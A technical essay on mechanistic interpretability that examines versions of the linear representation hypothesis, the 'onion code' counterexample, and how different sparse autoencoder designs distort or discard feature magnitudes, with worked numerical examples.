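Park, Choe and Veitch define a concept by pairs that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen". Lee and colleagues describe this account as containing three versions of the linear representation hypothesis: the pairs belong to a shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues unify the three with a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles that makes two concepts perpendicular if each can vary without the other. The proofs apply only to the last layer, just before the model computes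 its output scores.

The condition on pairs allows the difference vectors to vary in length. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes it as requiring all of them to lie in one positive cone. In the simplest case, every difference is a positive multiple of one vector v, so changing a circle into a square could move the activation by v when the shape is red and by 3v when it is blue. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) contrasts this with additive linearity, which requires the same change to add the same vector every time.

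Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, separate how a network stores features from how it can read them:

Linear representation: f = z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 + … + z_ma_m

Linear accessibility: |b_i · f − z_i| < ε for every feature i

Here f is the activation, z_i is the value of feature i, a_i is the vector that represents it, and b_i is the probe vector that reads it out. Both conditions must hold for every input considered.

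The two conditions require very different numbers of dimensions. Suppose at most k of m features are nonzero at once. If the decoder can be any function, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. One such decoder considers all the lists of feature values that would produce the activation and picks the one with the smallest total absolute value. For linear readouts, the k² log m dimensions mentioned earlier are enough, and the lower bound is on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k). For a million features with 100 active at once, ignoring the unknown constants, the formulas give about 900 dimensions for the general decoder and between 20,000 and 138,000 for linear readouts. The constants could change these numbers considerably, but the gap widens as k grows.

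### The argument from the onion code

The case against the strong hypothesis has five steps:

1. If the strong hypothesis is true, each feature that a network uses has its own direction, and distance along it measures only the feature's intensity.
2. The small recurrent networks use the token in each position as a feature.
3. A token's contribution points the same way in every position and differs only in size.
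4. So no direction belongs to a token in one particular position, and a change in size changes the content.
5. The strong hypothesis is therefore false.

The editing experiments are good evidence for step 2. Step 3 is only approximately true, because a contribution can also change direction from one position to the next. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the directions being exactly equal, since linear probes failed on the actual states.

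Step 1 is the weakest. It follows from intensity as scaling, but not from the 2022 formula, which lets two features have parallel vectors. A defender of linearity can therefore try to redescribe the features, change the coordinates, or make a weaker claim.

### Treating each token in each position as a feature

The onion code satisfies the 2022 formula if "A in first place" and "A in second place" are treated as two separate features, with the vectors e_A and 0.1e_A. With 30 tokens and nine positions, there are 270 such features, each either on or off, and the state for a nine-token sequence is the sum of nine of their vectors. Csordás and colleagues write the state in much the same way, as a sum of token vectors multiplied by the scales of their positions, plus a remainder. The code also meets the formal criterion for superposition given by Elhage and colleagues, which is that the matrix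 WᵀW is not invertible, because two parallel feature vectors are enough to make the matrix non-invertible.

This redescription is informative because it uses only 270 vectors to account for about 20 trillion possible sequences of nine tokens. Some other redescriptions are uninformative. For example, if every whole sequence were a feature, with the value 1 on that sequence and 0 on all others, each activation would be a "sum" of one vector, and every possible network would count as linear.

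Linear accessibility rules out the onion code even after the redescription. Let a_2 = ca_1 for some number c, so that the two vectors are parallel. To read feature 1 with an error below ε, its probe must satisfy b_1 · a_1 > 1 − ε when only feature 1 is on, and |b_1 · a_2| < ε when only feature 2 is on. Since b_1 · a_2 = c(b_1 · a_1), this requires

|c| < ε/(1 − ε)

The same reasoning applied to feature 2 gives 1/|c| < ε/(1 − ε). If ε is below ½, the right-hand side is below 1, so |c| would have to be both smaller and larger than 1. Two exactly parallel vectors therefore can't both be linearly accessible with an error small enough to distinguish 0 from 1. A threshold doesn't help if the features can occur together, for the same reason that no single threshold could find the second token in the two-token example.

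Garg and colleagues prove that all the representation vectors can point in almost the same direction and still be linearly accessible, as long as each feature's probe is nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors. For example, a_1 = (1, 0.1) and a_2 = (1, −0.1) are only 11 degrees apart, but the probe (0.5, 5) gives 1 for the first and 0 for the second. This probe is sensitive to noise, since an error of 0.1 in the second coordinate changes the result by 0.5. A small rotation with position could therefore make an onion-like code linearly accessible in principle. It evidently did not do so in the 64-unit networks, because linear probes almost always failed.

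The onion code meets some of the conditions in Park, Choe and Veitch's account of linear representation, but not all of them. Changing the second token from B to A adds 0.1(e_A − e_B) to the state whatever the first token is, so the pairs share a direction, and adding this vector changes the concept as it should. But a linear probe can't measure the concept, and changing the first token moves the state further in the same direction. Because the two tokens vary independently, the causal inner product would have to make their directions perpendicular, which is impossible because they are the same direction. *Do vision models know that three is three?* warns that linear separability does not guarantee consistent directions, and the onion code shows that the converse is also false.

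The redescribed code also fits poorly with the intensity-as-scaling condition, since shrinking the vector for "A in first place" to a tenth of its length produces "A in second place" rather than a weaker version of the original. A defender could answer that tokens do not come in degrees. The success of that answer depends on whether the condition covers scaled vectors that no input produces.

Redescribing features is sometimes justified. Lee and colleagues give the example of OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on records of Othello games, which Nanda and colleagues studied. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62% to 75% accurate, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The colours swap roles at every turn, so "black" was the wrong feature for a linear probe. The new features made the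 representation linearly readable, unlike the 270 token-position features.

### Why on/off values matter

A nonlinear decoder can still recover features with parallel vectors, but only if the features are either on or off. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) allows for both this case and features that vary in strength. It describes the number that multiplies a feature's vector as its weight, "or sometimes just presence or absence".

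Take the recipe, the sarcastic review and the legal contract, with coefficients of 2, 4 and 8 along the direction d. Treat them as three features with the vectors 2d, 4d and 8d and the values r, v and c. The total coefficient is

s = 2r + 4v + 8c

If each value is 0 or 1, the eight combinations give eight different sums: 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. A decoder with enough thresholds can therefore recover the three features exactly, and a coefficient of 6 can only mean a recipe (2) together with a review (4). If the values can vary, a single coefficient can't determine all three. A coefficient of 6 could then also mean a review at 1.5 times its usual strength, or a contract (8) at 0.75 times its usual strength.

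A little variation does no harm. Let every feature that is on have a value between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. The hardest combinations to tell apart are 12 (review and contract) and 14 (all three), and they stay separate as long as

12(1 + δ) < 14(1 − δ)

This holds for δ below 1/13, or about 7.7%.

The feature with the shortest vector can also be graded. If r takes any value from 0 to 1 while v and c stay on/off, the coefficients fill the ranges 0–2, 4–6, 8–10 and 12–14. These ranges don't overlap, so a coefficient of 9 means a contract with half a recipe. If the review is graded instead, its contribution can be anything from 0 to 4, so the coefficient no longer always shows whether a recipe is present.

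The general decoding theorem that Garg and colleagues cite doesn't help here, because it covers features with continuous values. The contract feature at half strength and the review feature at full strength both produce 4d, so no decoder can distinguish them. An arrangement that satisfies the theorem therefore can't contain parallel vectors.

A token is either present or absent, so a network can use the size of its activation to encode something other than degree. Sarcasm and temperature do come in degrees, so if a network encoded them the same way, a change in degree would be indistinguishable from a change in what the activation represents.

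### Choosing coordinates in which the code is linear

Another defence of the linear hypothesis changes the coordinates but not the network's features. Csordás and colleagues note that any reversible function can define the features of an activation, and they construct one for the onion code. It converts the state into a list of token vectors, one for each position, plus a remainder. The function is approximately reversible, and in the new coordinates each position has its own subspace, as the linear hypothesis predicts. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues similarly wrote that their examples of nonlinear representations could be seen as linear ones "with more exotic features".

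However, a suitable function exists for any set of distinct activations. For example, a function can map the coefficients 2, 4 and 8 to (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the hypothesis allows every reversible function, it excludes only codes that lose information.

A useful claim about a representation therefore has to state which changes of coordinates leave it essentially the same, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues. The more changes the claim allows, the fewer properties it can attribute to the representation. Rotations preserve lengths and angles. Invertible linear maps generally preserve neither, but they preserve lines and subspaces. They also preserve the ratio between two parallel vectors, since A(0.1v) = 0.1(Av) for any matrix A. The tenfold difference between "A first" and "A second" therefore does not depend on the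 choice of units or axes, whereas the norm of a single vector can. A nonlinear map can remove the difference.

Yao and colleagues also show that "direction" can mean different things within one study. Arditi and colleagues calculated a vector for a language model's refusal of requests. In one experiment they added the vector to the model's activations without rescaling it, so its length affected the result. In another they removed the activations' component along the vector, so only its orientation mattered. If a feature is purely an orientation, "A first" and "A second" are the same feature by definition, and the theory cannot describe the difference between them.

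The change of coordinates also removes the main rationale for the hypothesis, which is that the next layer can read a linear feature in one step. This no longer holds for the onion code, because computing its new coordinates takes one step per token.

### Claiming that most features are linear

Smith's strong hypothesis covers "all (or the vast majority of)" features. Csordás et al. and Lee et al. both leave out the words in brackets, which makes the hypothesis easier to refute. A few small networks trained on an artificial task can refute a claim about all features in all networks, but they are hardly evidence about the majority of features.

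Testing the majority claim would require counting features, and researchers have no agreed way to do that. The result could also differ greatly between networks. For example, most token-position features would fail in the 64-unit recurrent networks and pass in the largest ones.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. It adds that some interpretable features are approximately linear and often scale monotonically over a useful range. It cites the onion code as evidence and attributes it partly to small language models, but Csordás and colleagues found it only in gated recurrent units. The other evidence it cites, such as features that lie on curves, is more relevant to transformers.

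The weak hypothesis cannot be falsified because, as Lee and colleagues point out, its defenders can always reply that a nonlinear feature was not one of the "some" that the hypothesis says are linear. Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general question with one about a single feature in a given model, at a given layer and on a given dataset. The model represents the feature linearly if a linear readout predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. Finding out whether the model uses that representation requires an intervention. By this standard, the first token in a small recurrent network should count as linear and the later ones should not.

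### When meaning changes with angle

Some features need more than one dimension without posing the same problem. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. No single direction captures the whole circle, so the circle contradicts the claim that features are one-dimensional. But it can satisfy both of Olah's conditions. Each day has its own ray from the centre. Moving outwards along Monday's ray represents Monday more strongly, and the day changes only with the angle. Olah describes such a feature as resembling an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, each with a fixed meaning. He suggests that treating them as one feature is more natural if the points in between also mean something, for example if "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday.

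The circle separates content from intensity because it has two coordinates for two unknowns. Neighbouring days on an evenly spaced circle are about 51 degrees apart, so Tuesday at an intensity of 1.6 has a coefficient of about 1 along Monday's direction, the same as Monday at an intensity of 1. The perpendicular coordinate distinguishes them, since it is about 1.25 for Tuesday and 0 for Monday. A ray has only one coordinate, so content that changes along it can't be separated from intensity in this way.

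Linear readability is hard to achieve for points on a curve, because nearby points are almost parallel. Olah suspected that networks might bend such curves through extra dimensions to keep the points further apart, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with its character counts.

The choice of zero point can determine whether content varies along a ray or with angle. Adding a constant second coordinate to the recipe, the review and the contract gives activations of (2, 1), (4, 1) and (8, 1). Measured from the origin, they lie at angles of about 27, 14 and 7 degrees. Doubling the recipe's activation gives (4, 2), which has the same angle as the recipe and does not represent a review. But measured from (0, 1), all three lie on one ray, and doubling the recipe's distance from that point gives the review's activation. Olah allows a bias to shift the zero point for all features, so the same three activations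 can satisfy intensity as scaling or violate it. Researchers therefore have to establish which activation represents the absence of all three before they can apply the condition.

### What each definition permits and forbids

| Definition | Permits | Forbids | Leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features as directions with values (Elhage and colleagues) | Parallel vectors of different lengths for different features | Activations that are not a weighted sum of feature vectors | What counts as a feature |
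| Addition and scaling (Olah) | Content that changes with angle | Content that changes along a ray | The zero point, and whether scaling applies to on/off features |
| Addition and scaling with linear readability | Readouts with some noise | Features whose intensity no linear function can recover | How much noise is acceptable, especially on curves |
| Strong hypothesis (Smith) | A small minority of nonlinear features | Magnitude coding of identity as the usual format | How to count features |
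| Weak hypothesis (Smith) | Magnitude coding of identity for any number of features, as long as some others are linear | Only the complete absence of linear features | Which features are linear |
| Park, Choe and Veitch | Changes of different length along one direction | One direction for two concepts that vary independently | Earlier layers, and concepts without a natural opposite, such as the Golden Gate Bridge |
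| Linear accessibility (Garg and colleagues) | Nearly parallel vectors, given suitable probes | Exactly parallel vectors, for errors below ½ | Whether the network uses what a probe can read |
| One feature, model, layer and dataset at a time (Lee and colleagues) | Different verdicts for different positions in one network | Calling a feature linear when every linear readout exceeds the error tolerance | How large the tolerance should be |

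## How faithfully sparse autoencoders measure magnitude

Testing linearity in a real model, under any definition, requires numerical values for the features, which researchers usually get from a sparse autoencoder. The usual training method until 2024 made these values systematically too small. Its replacements mostly avoid this problem, but they can lose weak activations altogether.

### How a penalty on size causes shrinkage

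Early SAEs kept most latents inactive by adding an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the latents' values. Take a single latent whose true value on some input is x, and let f be the value that the SAE gives it. If the decoder direction has norm 1, the loss is

(x − f)² + λf, with f ≥ 0

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative with respect to f is −2(x − f) + λ, which is zero at

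f = x − λ/2

If the true value x is below λ/2, the loss is lowest at f = 0. With λ = 0.4, the SAE subtracts 0.2 from every value above 0.2 and sets smaller values to zero. A true value of 2 becomes 1.8, and 0.5 becomes 0.3. Researchers call this underestimation shrinkage.

Shrinkage preserves the differences between the remaining values but distorts their ratios. Subtracting 0.2 from values of 2 and 0.5, for example, leaves 1.8 and 0.3, which raises the ratio from four to six. If the latent measures intensity, this exaggerates the contrast between strong and weak cases. Shrinkage is less of a problem if separate bands of values carry different meanings. The recipe, the review and the contract, with coefficients of 2, 4 and 8, would move to 1.8, 3.8 and 7.8 and stay just as far apart.

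The subtraction is constant only when a latent is active alone. Otherwise, the error in its value depends on which other latents are active. If two latents are active together and their directions have cosine similarity ρ, minimising the loss over both values subtracts λ/(2(1 + ρ)) from each. With λ = 0.4, this is about 0.15 when ρ = 0.3 and 0.29 when ρ = −0.3.

### A penalty on the number of active latents

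Suppose the loss instead includes a fixed cost λ for each active latent, whatever its value. This is an L0 penalty. For one latent, setting f to 0 gives a loss of x². Any positive f gives (x − f)² + λ, which is lowest at f = x, where the loss is just λ. The latent should therefore be active only if x² > λ:

f = x if x > √λ, and 0 otherwise

With λ = 0.4, the cut-off is about 0.63:

| True value | L1 penalty | L0 penalty |
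|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2 |

The L0 penalty keeps the larger values exact but deletes 0.5, which the L1 penalty only reduces. However, the same λ sets a different cutoff under each penalty. With λ = 0.04, an L0 penalty would delete only values up to 0.2, the same cutoff as the L1 penalty here, and leave larger values exact.

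Early SAEs used the L1 penalty because gradient descent cannot directly minimize the number of active latents. That number changes only in jumps, so its slope is zero everywhere else and gradient descent has nothing to follow.

### One threshold with two jobs

An ordinary ReLU latent makes magnitude even harder to measure accurately, because its bias determines both when it is active and the point from which its value is measured. The latent's value is ReLU(z + b), where z is the encoder's weighted sum and the bias b is usually negative. The latent is active only when z exceeds −b, and its value is the size of that excess.

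In the earlier example, lowering the bias by 0.4 to remove noise also reduced a true value of 3 to 2.6. Larger weights can correct this at only one value. Multiplying the output by 1.15 restores the 3, but it turns a true 1 into 0.69 and a true 5 into 5.3.

### Rescaling the values after training

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, looked for shrinkage in SAEs trained on Pythia-70m, a small language model. In five of the model's six layers, the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the original activations.

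Their remedy multiplies each latent's value by its own factor before the decoder uses it. They froze the encoder, removed the sparsity penalty and trained the factors to reduce the reconstruction error. This lowered the squared error by 6% and closed 16% of the gap in perplexity between the original model and the model running on reconstructions. Training the decoder as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%. Training the encoder made far more latents active, which defeats the purpose of a sparse autoencoder.

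Multiplying every value by the same factor can't undo the subtraction of a fixed amount. In the example with λ = 0.4, a factor of 1.11 turns 1.8 back into 2, but it turns 0.3 into only 0.33. Values that the penalty reduced to zero stay at zero.

The one-latent calculation predicts that latents with weaker activations need larger factors, and Wright and Sharkey found that they do (the correlation with the logarithm of activation strength was −0.71). But latents that were active more often also needed larger factors (the correlation with the logarithm of frequency was 0.79), which the calculation doesn't explain.

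Wright and Sharkey also describe a cause of underestimation other than the L1 penalty. Noise in a regression's input makes the learned coefficient too small, an effect known as regression dilution. If the variance of the noise is a quarter of the variance of the signal, the coefficient is 1/1.25, or 80%, of its true value. In an SAE, interference between features could act as this noise, and they expect the effect to be strongest for rare features. Because the effect arises in the encoder, their method doesn't correct it, and removing the L1 penalty would not be enough to prevent it.

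### Separate paths for activity and size

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, split the two jobs of the ReLU threshold. A latent in a Gated SAE computes

gate = z + b_gate

size = ReLU(rz + b_size)

and has the value "size" if the gate is positive, and 0 otherwise. Both paths use the same weighted sum z, but each has its own bias, and the size path has its own scale r.

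The L1 penalty applies only to the gate's positive values. It shrinks these values, but they determine only whether the latent is active. The main reconstruction error can't train the gate because a yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient. A second task therefore trains the gate's values to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder.

To measure shrinkage, Rajamanoharan and colleagues calculated the number γ that minimises the squared error when all of an SAE's reconstructions are divided by it. A γ of 1 means no overall bias, and a γ of 0.8 means the reconstructions should be 25% longer. In their 2024 experiments, γ was about 1 for Gated SAEs. For ordinary SAEs it was below 1, and it fell further as the penalty grew. Gated SAEs also needed about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for comparable reconstructions.

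This measure is better than the ratio of lengths in the Pythia-70m study, because a reconstruction that misses part of the activation is shorter than the original even if it is unbiased. If the missing part makes up 20% of the average squared norm, then even with no shrinkage the reconstruction has about √0.8, or 89%, of the original length. This may explain some of the shortfall in Pythia-70m.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of an ordinary SAE and trained a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the performance gap with Gated SAEs. They concluded that most of the Gated SAEs' advantage came from better encoder and decoder directions. An L1 penalty can therefore affect which property a latent measures as well as the size of its value.

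### Keeping only the largest values

A TopK SAE needs no sparsity penalty, because it keeps exactly k latents on every token. Gao and colleagues, who introduced TopK SAEs for language models in 2024, tested whether doing without the penalty prevents shrinkage. They ran the encoder, froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, and adjusted only the positive values to minimise the reconstruction error. If an SAE underestimates its values, this adjustment should increase them. The values increased on average for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, but not for TopK SAEs.

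Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy network that compresses 32 possible features into eight dimensions. On average, the adjustment raised the values by 22.5% in the L1 SAE and lowered them by only 0.05% in the TopK SAE. It reduced the squared error by 91% in the L1 SAE and by 65% in the TopK SAE. Many TopK values were therefore inaccurate, even though they had almost no bias on average.

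Because the autoencoder keeps a fixed number of latents, k, for every token, it can delete a substantial value when a token has many strong features and keep weak latents when a token has few strong features.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relaxed this limit in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by applying it to a whole batch of tokens. With n tokens in a batch, training keeps the nk largest values wherever they occur. In one such SAE, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80.

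The batch rule makes a token's values depend on the rest of its batch, which would be awkward when researchers use the finished SAE. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the rule with a fixed threshold, the average over many batches of the smallest value that the rule kept. In their 2024 tests, BatchTopK gave better reconstructions than TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. But the threshold is the same for every latent, and *Sparse but Wrong* argues that a single threshold can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

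### How a JumpReLU threshold learns

A JumpReLU SAE has a separate threshold θ for each latent, and its training can use the L0 penalty itself, but a slope for θ is hard to find. If θ is 1 and a token's pre-activation (the encoder's output before the threshold) is 3, raising θ to 1.001 doesn't change the loss on that token, or on almost any other.

The average loss over many tokens does change smoothly. Raising θ from 1 to 1.001 turns the latent off only on the few tokens whose pre-activations lie between those two numbers. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) explains that the average number of active latents is the sum of the probabilities that each pre-activation exceeds its threshold, and that each probability has a derivative with respect to that threshold.

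For a latent on its own, turning it off on a token right at the threshold adds θ² to the squared error and saves the cost λ. If p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, the average loss changes with θ at the rate

(θ² − λ)p(θ)

This is zero at θ = √λ, the cut-off derived above. When many latents overlap, the θ² term must account for the rest of the reconstruction, but the trade-off is the same.

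Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope using only the tokens whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around θ. The SAE uses the true jump to compute its output, but to compute gradients it replaces the slope of the jump with a narrow rectangle of width ε, a technique known as a straight-through estimator. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because it contains few tokens, and biased if the window is too wide, because it includes tokens that a small change in θ would not affect.

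The L0 penalty provides a gradient only for the thresholds. The SAE's weights are trained only on the reconstruction error, so the penalty doesn't shrink the activations that remain above their thresholds.

In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, using about 131,000 latents in each. With the same number of active latents, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated SAEs and at least as faithfully as TopK SAEs. Human raters found the latents of all three types about equally interpretable. A Gated SAE with shared weights is mathematically a JumpReLU SAE trained by a different method.

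Researchers still use both JumpReLU and TopK. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains JumpReLU SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, while *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses TopK to avoid shrinkage.

He and colleagues used a window 0.001 wide and batches of 20,480 tokens. If a latent's pre-activations had a density of 0.1 near its threshold, only about two tokens per batch would fall in the window. The best width depends on the data. For synthetic data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used a width of 1.0, a thousand times larger.

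Both projects also set a target for the average number of active latents. The target the researchers choose partly determines each latent's cut-off, and so which weak activations disappear.

### Values near the cut-off

The table shows the result of applying each rule to one latent on three tokens, assuming all latents have perpendicular directions. The L1 penalty has λ = 0.4, TopK keeps two latents, and the JumpReLU threshold is 0.63.

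| Method | True value 2, others 5 and 0.5 | True value 2, others 5 and 4 | True value 0.5, others 5 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| L1 penalty, then rescaling by 1.11 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |
| TopK | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| JumpReLU | 2 | 2 | 0 |

TopK keeps the weak value in the last column but removes a value four times as large in the middle column. JumpReLU gives equal values the same output, but it sets every value below its threshold to zero, so differences among those values are lost.

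An SAE's threshold doesn't show how much weak information the SAE discards. In the Gemma-2-2B experiments of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), the BatchTopK threshold fell as the SAE activated more latents, as expected. The JumpReLU thresholds rose instead, but the encoder biases rose too, so the higher thresholds may only have offset them.

Values close to a cut-off can also change abruptly. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) studied a TopK SAE that keeps 256 of 2,048 latents. The median gap between the weakest pre-activation it kept and the strongest it dropped was only 0.0001.

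They then trained SAEs that add random noise before choosing the active latents, and ran each one twice on the same tokens. They measured agreement as the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one. At the lowest noise level, with a standard deviation of 0.05, agreement was 29% for TopK, 21% for BatchTopK and 71% for JumpReLU, compared with about 7% expected by chance. But strong noise made JumpReLU miss its target of 256 active latents, and at the highest noise level it activated only about 122.

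These percentages don't describe ordinary SAEs, which add no noise. Even the lowest noise level was hundreds of times the median gap, and the experiments used one layer of one small model. But tiny differences can matter even without added noise. Bal found that in a poorly trained TopK SAE, rounding differences between the Windows and Linux builds of the same software could change whether a latent near the cut-off was active, which changed the count of recovered features by one. The results for a well-trained SAE did not change.

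Replacing the selection rule after training can also alter weak values. According to *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), some released TopK SAEs come with a fixed threshold for later use. This threshold keeps the same number of latents active on average as the exact TopK rule, but the number varies from token to token. If one researcher uses the threshold and another uses TopK with the same SAE, one can therefore get zero and the other a positive value for the same latent on the same token. Gao and colleagues found that a fixed threshold reconstructed activations as well as TopK only when it left fewer latents active than in training. Training with several values of k at once almost removed this difference.

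### Comparing one latent across inputs

The safest comparison is between positive values of one latent in one SAE. Shrinkage mostly preserves their order, so a value of 6 usually indicates a larger contribution from that latent than a value of 3. We can conclude that the contribution is twice as large only if the SAE has no shrinkage, zero corresponds to the absence of the property the latent represents, and the SAE preserves the lengths of its inputs. The last condition rules out SAEs that rescale every activation to norm 1.

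A zero is harder to interpret. The property may be absent, its value may be below the threshold, or TopK may have kept stronger latents instead. The pre-activation can show whether a latent only just missed the cut-off, but not always whether the property was present, because interference also affects the pre-activation. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) had to set its own tolerance for SAEs without learned thresholds, because so many directions are nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space that inactivity and weak alignment are difficult to tell apart.

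A latent can also be inactive when its property is strongly present. *A is for Absorption* describes how this happens when one feature is a special case of another, as algebra is of mathematics. Two latents could represent an algebra text, one for mathematics and one for algebra. But if the algebra latent's direction also includes the mathematics component, the algebra latent alone is enough. Optimising for sparsity favours this solution, so the mathematics latent stays at zero on the algebra text.

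*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* found that the general latent was sometimes weakly active instead of inactive when the relative strengths of the two features varied. A mathematics latent could therefore have a low value because another latent represents most of the mathematics, not because the text contains little of it. TopK and JumpReLU don't remove this problem, because they also limit the number of active latents.

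### Comparing different latents

If all decoder directions have norm 1, a latent with value 5 adds a vector of length 5 to the reconstruction. Two latents with value 5 therefore add vectors of equal length. If one represents sarcasm and the other the Golden Gate Bridge, their equal values don't mean that the text is as sarcastic as it is relevant to the bridge, because the two properties have no common unit. Comparing each value with the latent's usual range, or comparing the effects of removing each contribution from the model, makes more sense.

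Shrinkage also biases comparisons between latents, since subtracting 0.2 removes 40% of a value of 0.5 but only 4% of a value of 5. A latent may also combine several features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with fewer latents than there are underlying features merges parts of correlated features into its latents. The value of such a latent partly measures the features that usually occur with its main one.

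### Comparing different SAEs

Values from different SAEs are comparable only after several adjustments. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) recommend matching the data and the average number of active latents, and recording how each SAE normalises its decoder, because the normalisation changes the scale of the values. Comparisons between layers are also complicated by changes in activation scale with depth. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) found that SAEs trained on raw activations from Gemma-2-2B were stable in early layers and increasingly unstable in later ones, largely because of these changes in scale.

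Two SAEs trained with identical settings may not have corresponding latents. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few extremely large activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. SAEs from separate training runs reconstructed this direction from different sets of latents. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents in one run had no match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. Removing the dominant direction before training, and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards, raised the share of the top 50 latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

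A dominant direction can also make an SAE's overall scores misleading. One SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. In such a model, γ could be close to 1 even if the SAE underestimated nearly every other feature.

When two SAEs' latents don't match, researchers can still compare their reconstructions. They can undo any rescaling of the inputs and calculate each reconstruction's coefficient along the same fixed direction. This gives both results in the model's own units, however each SAE divides the activation among its latents. Comparing each coefficient with that of the original activation shows how much each SAE has lost along that direction.

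## Which sparse autoencoders can separate concepts that lie on the same line

A sparse autoencoder could put several concepts into one latent even if it measured every coefficient perfectly. If recipes, sarcastic reviews and legal contracts have coefficients of 2, 4 and 8 along one direction, a single latent can match all three values, but it would need a separate label for each. Whether each concept can have its own latent depends partly on which regions of activation space a latent can be active in.

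### Receptive fields

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur and colleagues call the set of activations that switch on a latent its "receptive field", a term from neuroscience. For a ReLU or JumpReLU latent, this set is a half-space, the higher-dimensional version of the half-line that cannot select only the reviews.

The receptive field of a TopK latent depends on the other latents. In the simplest version, without encoder biases, multiplying an activation by any positive number leaves the order of the pre-activations unchanged, so the same latents stay active along a ray from the origin. Their receptive fields consist of pyramids with their tips at the origin, which separate concepts by angle but not by distance. Typical TopK SAEs first subtract a learned offset from the activation, which moves the tips to another point. If the line through the recipes, reviews and contracts misses that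 point, the three lie at different angles from it and TopK could separate them.

If each latent has its own bias, competition between latents can divide even a ray into bands. Suppose k = 1, so only the largest latent stays active, and three latents compute 2s − 2, 4s − 8 and 8s − 32 from the coefficient s. The first is largest when s is below 3, the second when s is between 3 and 6, and the third when s is above 6, so each concept has its own latent.

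But training doesn't reward using a separate latent for each band. One latent with decoder direction d can reconstruct 2d, 4d and 8d perfectly by itself, so using three latents would reduce neither the error nor the number of active latents. If a model uses bands along a line, a standard SAE will probably put them all in one latent, as different ranges of its value.

### Clusters with different norms

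Hindupur and colleagues tested the effect of receptive fields on six artificial concepts in two dimensions, each a round cluster of points. The centres were 60 degrees apart, and their norms alternated between 1 and 3. A half-plane can separate any of the three outer clusters from the rest. The inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones, so any half-plane that covers an inner cluster also covers at least one outer cluster.

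The researchers scored latents by F1, which combines precision (the share of the points activating the latent that belong to the concept) and recall (the share of the concept's points that activate the latent). ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached an F1 of 1 for an outer cluster but never more than 0.5 for an inner one. A latent that is active on an inner cluster and two others has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.5. The best half-plane would cover the inner cluster and only one other, for an F1 of about 0.67, so the shape of the receptive fields doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

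The TopK SAEs did rather poorly on both kinds of cluster, although their best latent captured the outer cluster well. Yet they had the lowest reconstruction error of all the designs when many latents were active. Hindupur and colleagues attribute this to two latents that acted as perpendicular axes for all the data. Axes can describe the position of every point without isolating any cluster, so a low reconstruction error is not evidence that an SAE has separated the concepts.

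The test is artificial, and its clusters all lie in different directions from the origin, so direction alone identifies each cluster. Rescaling every point to norm 1 would spread the clusters evenly around a circle, where a half-plane could separate any one of them from the rest. The same rescaling would put recipes, reviews and contracts at a single point, because they share a direction. The experiment shows that unequal norms can cause problems, but it doesn't test bands of different meanings along one direction.

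A combination of latents can identify a concept better than any single latent does. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on a two-dimensional concept surrounded by others. In a ReLU SAE, the best single latent had an F1 of 0.405, but requiring seven particular latents to be active at once raised it to 0.887. In a TopK SAE, requiring three raised it from 0.441 to 0.958.

This is less promising for bands on a line. Isolating the reviews takes two latents, and the one that is active below 5 would also be active whenever the coefficient was zero. The coefficient would be zero for nearly all texts, and SAE training discourages latents that are active so often.

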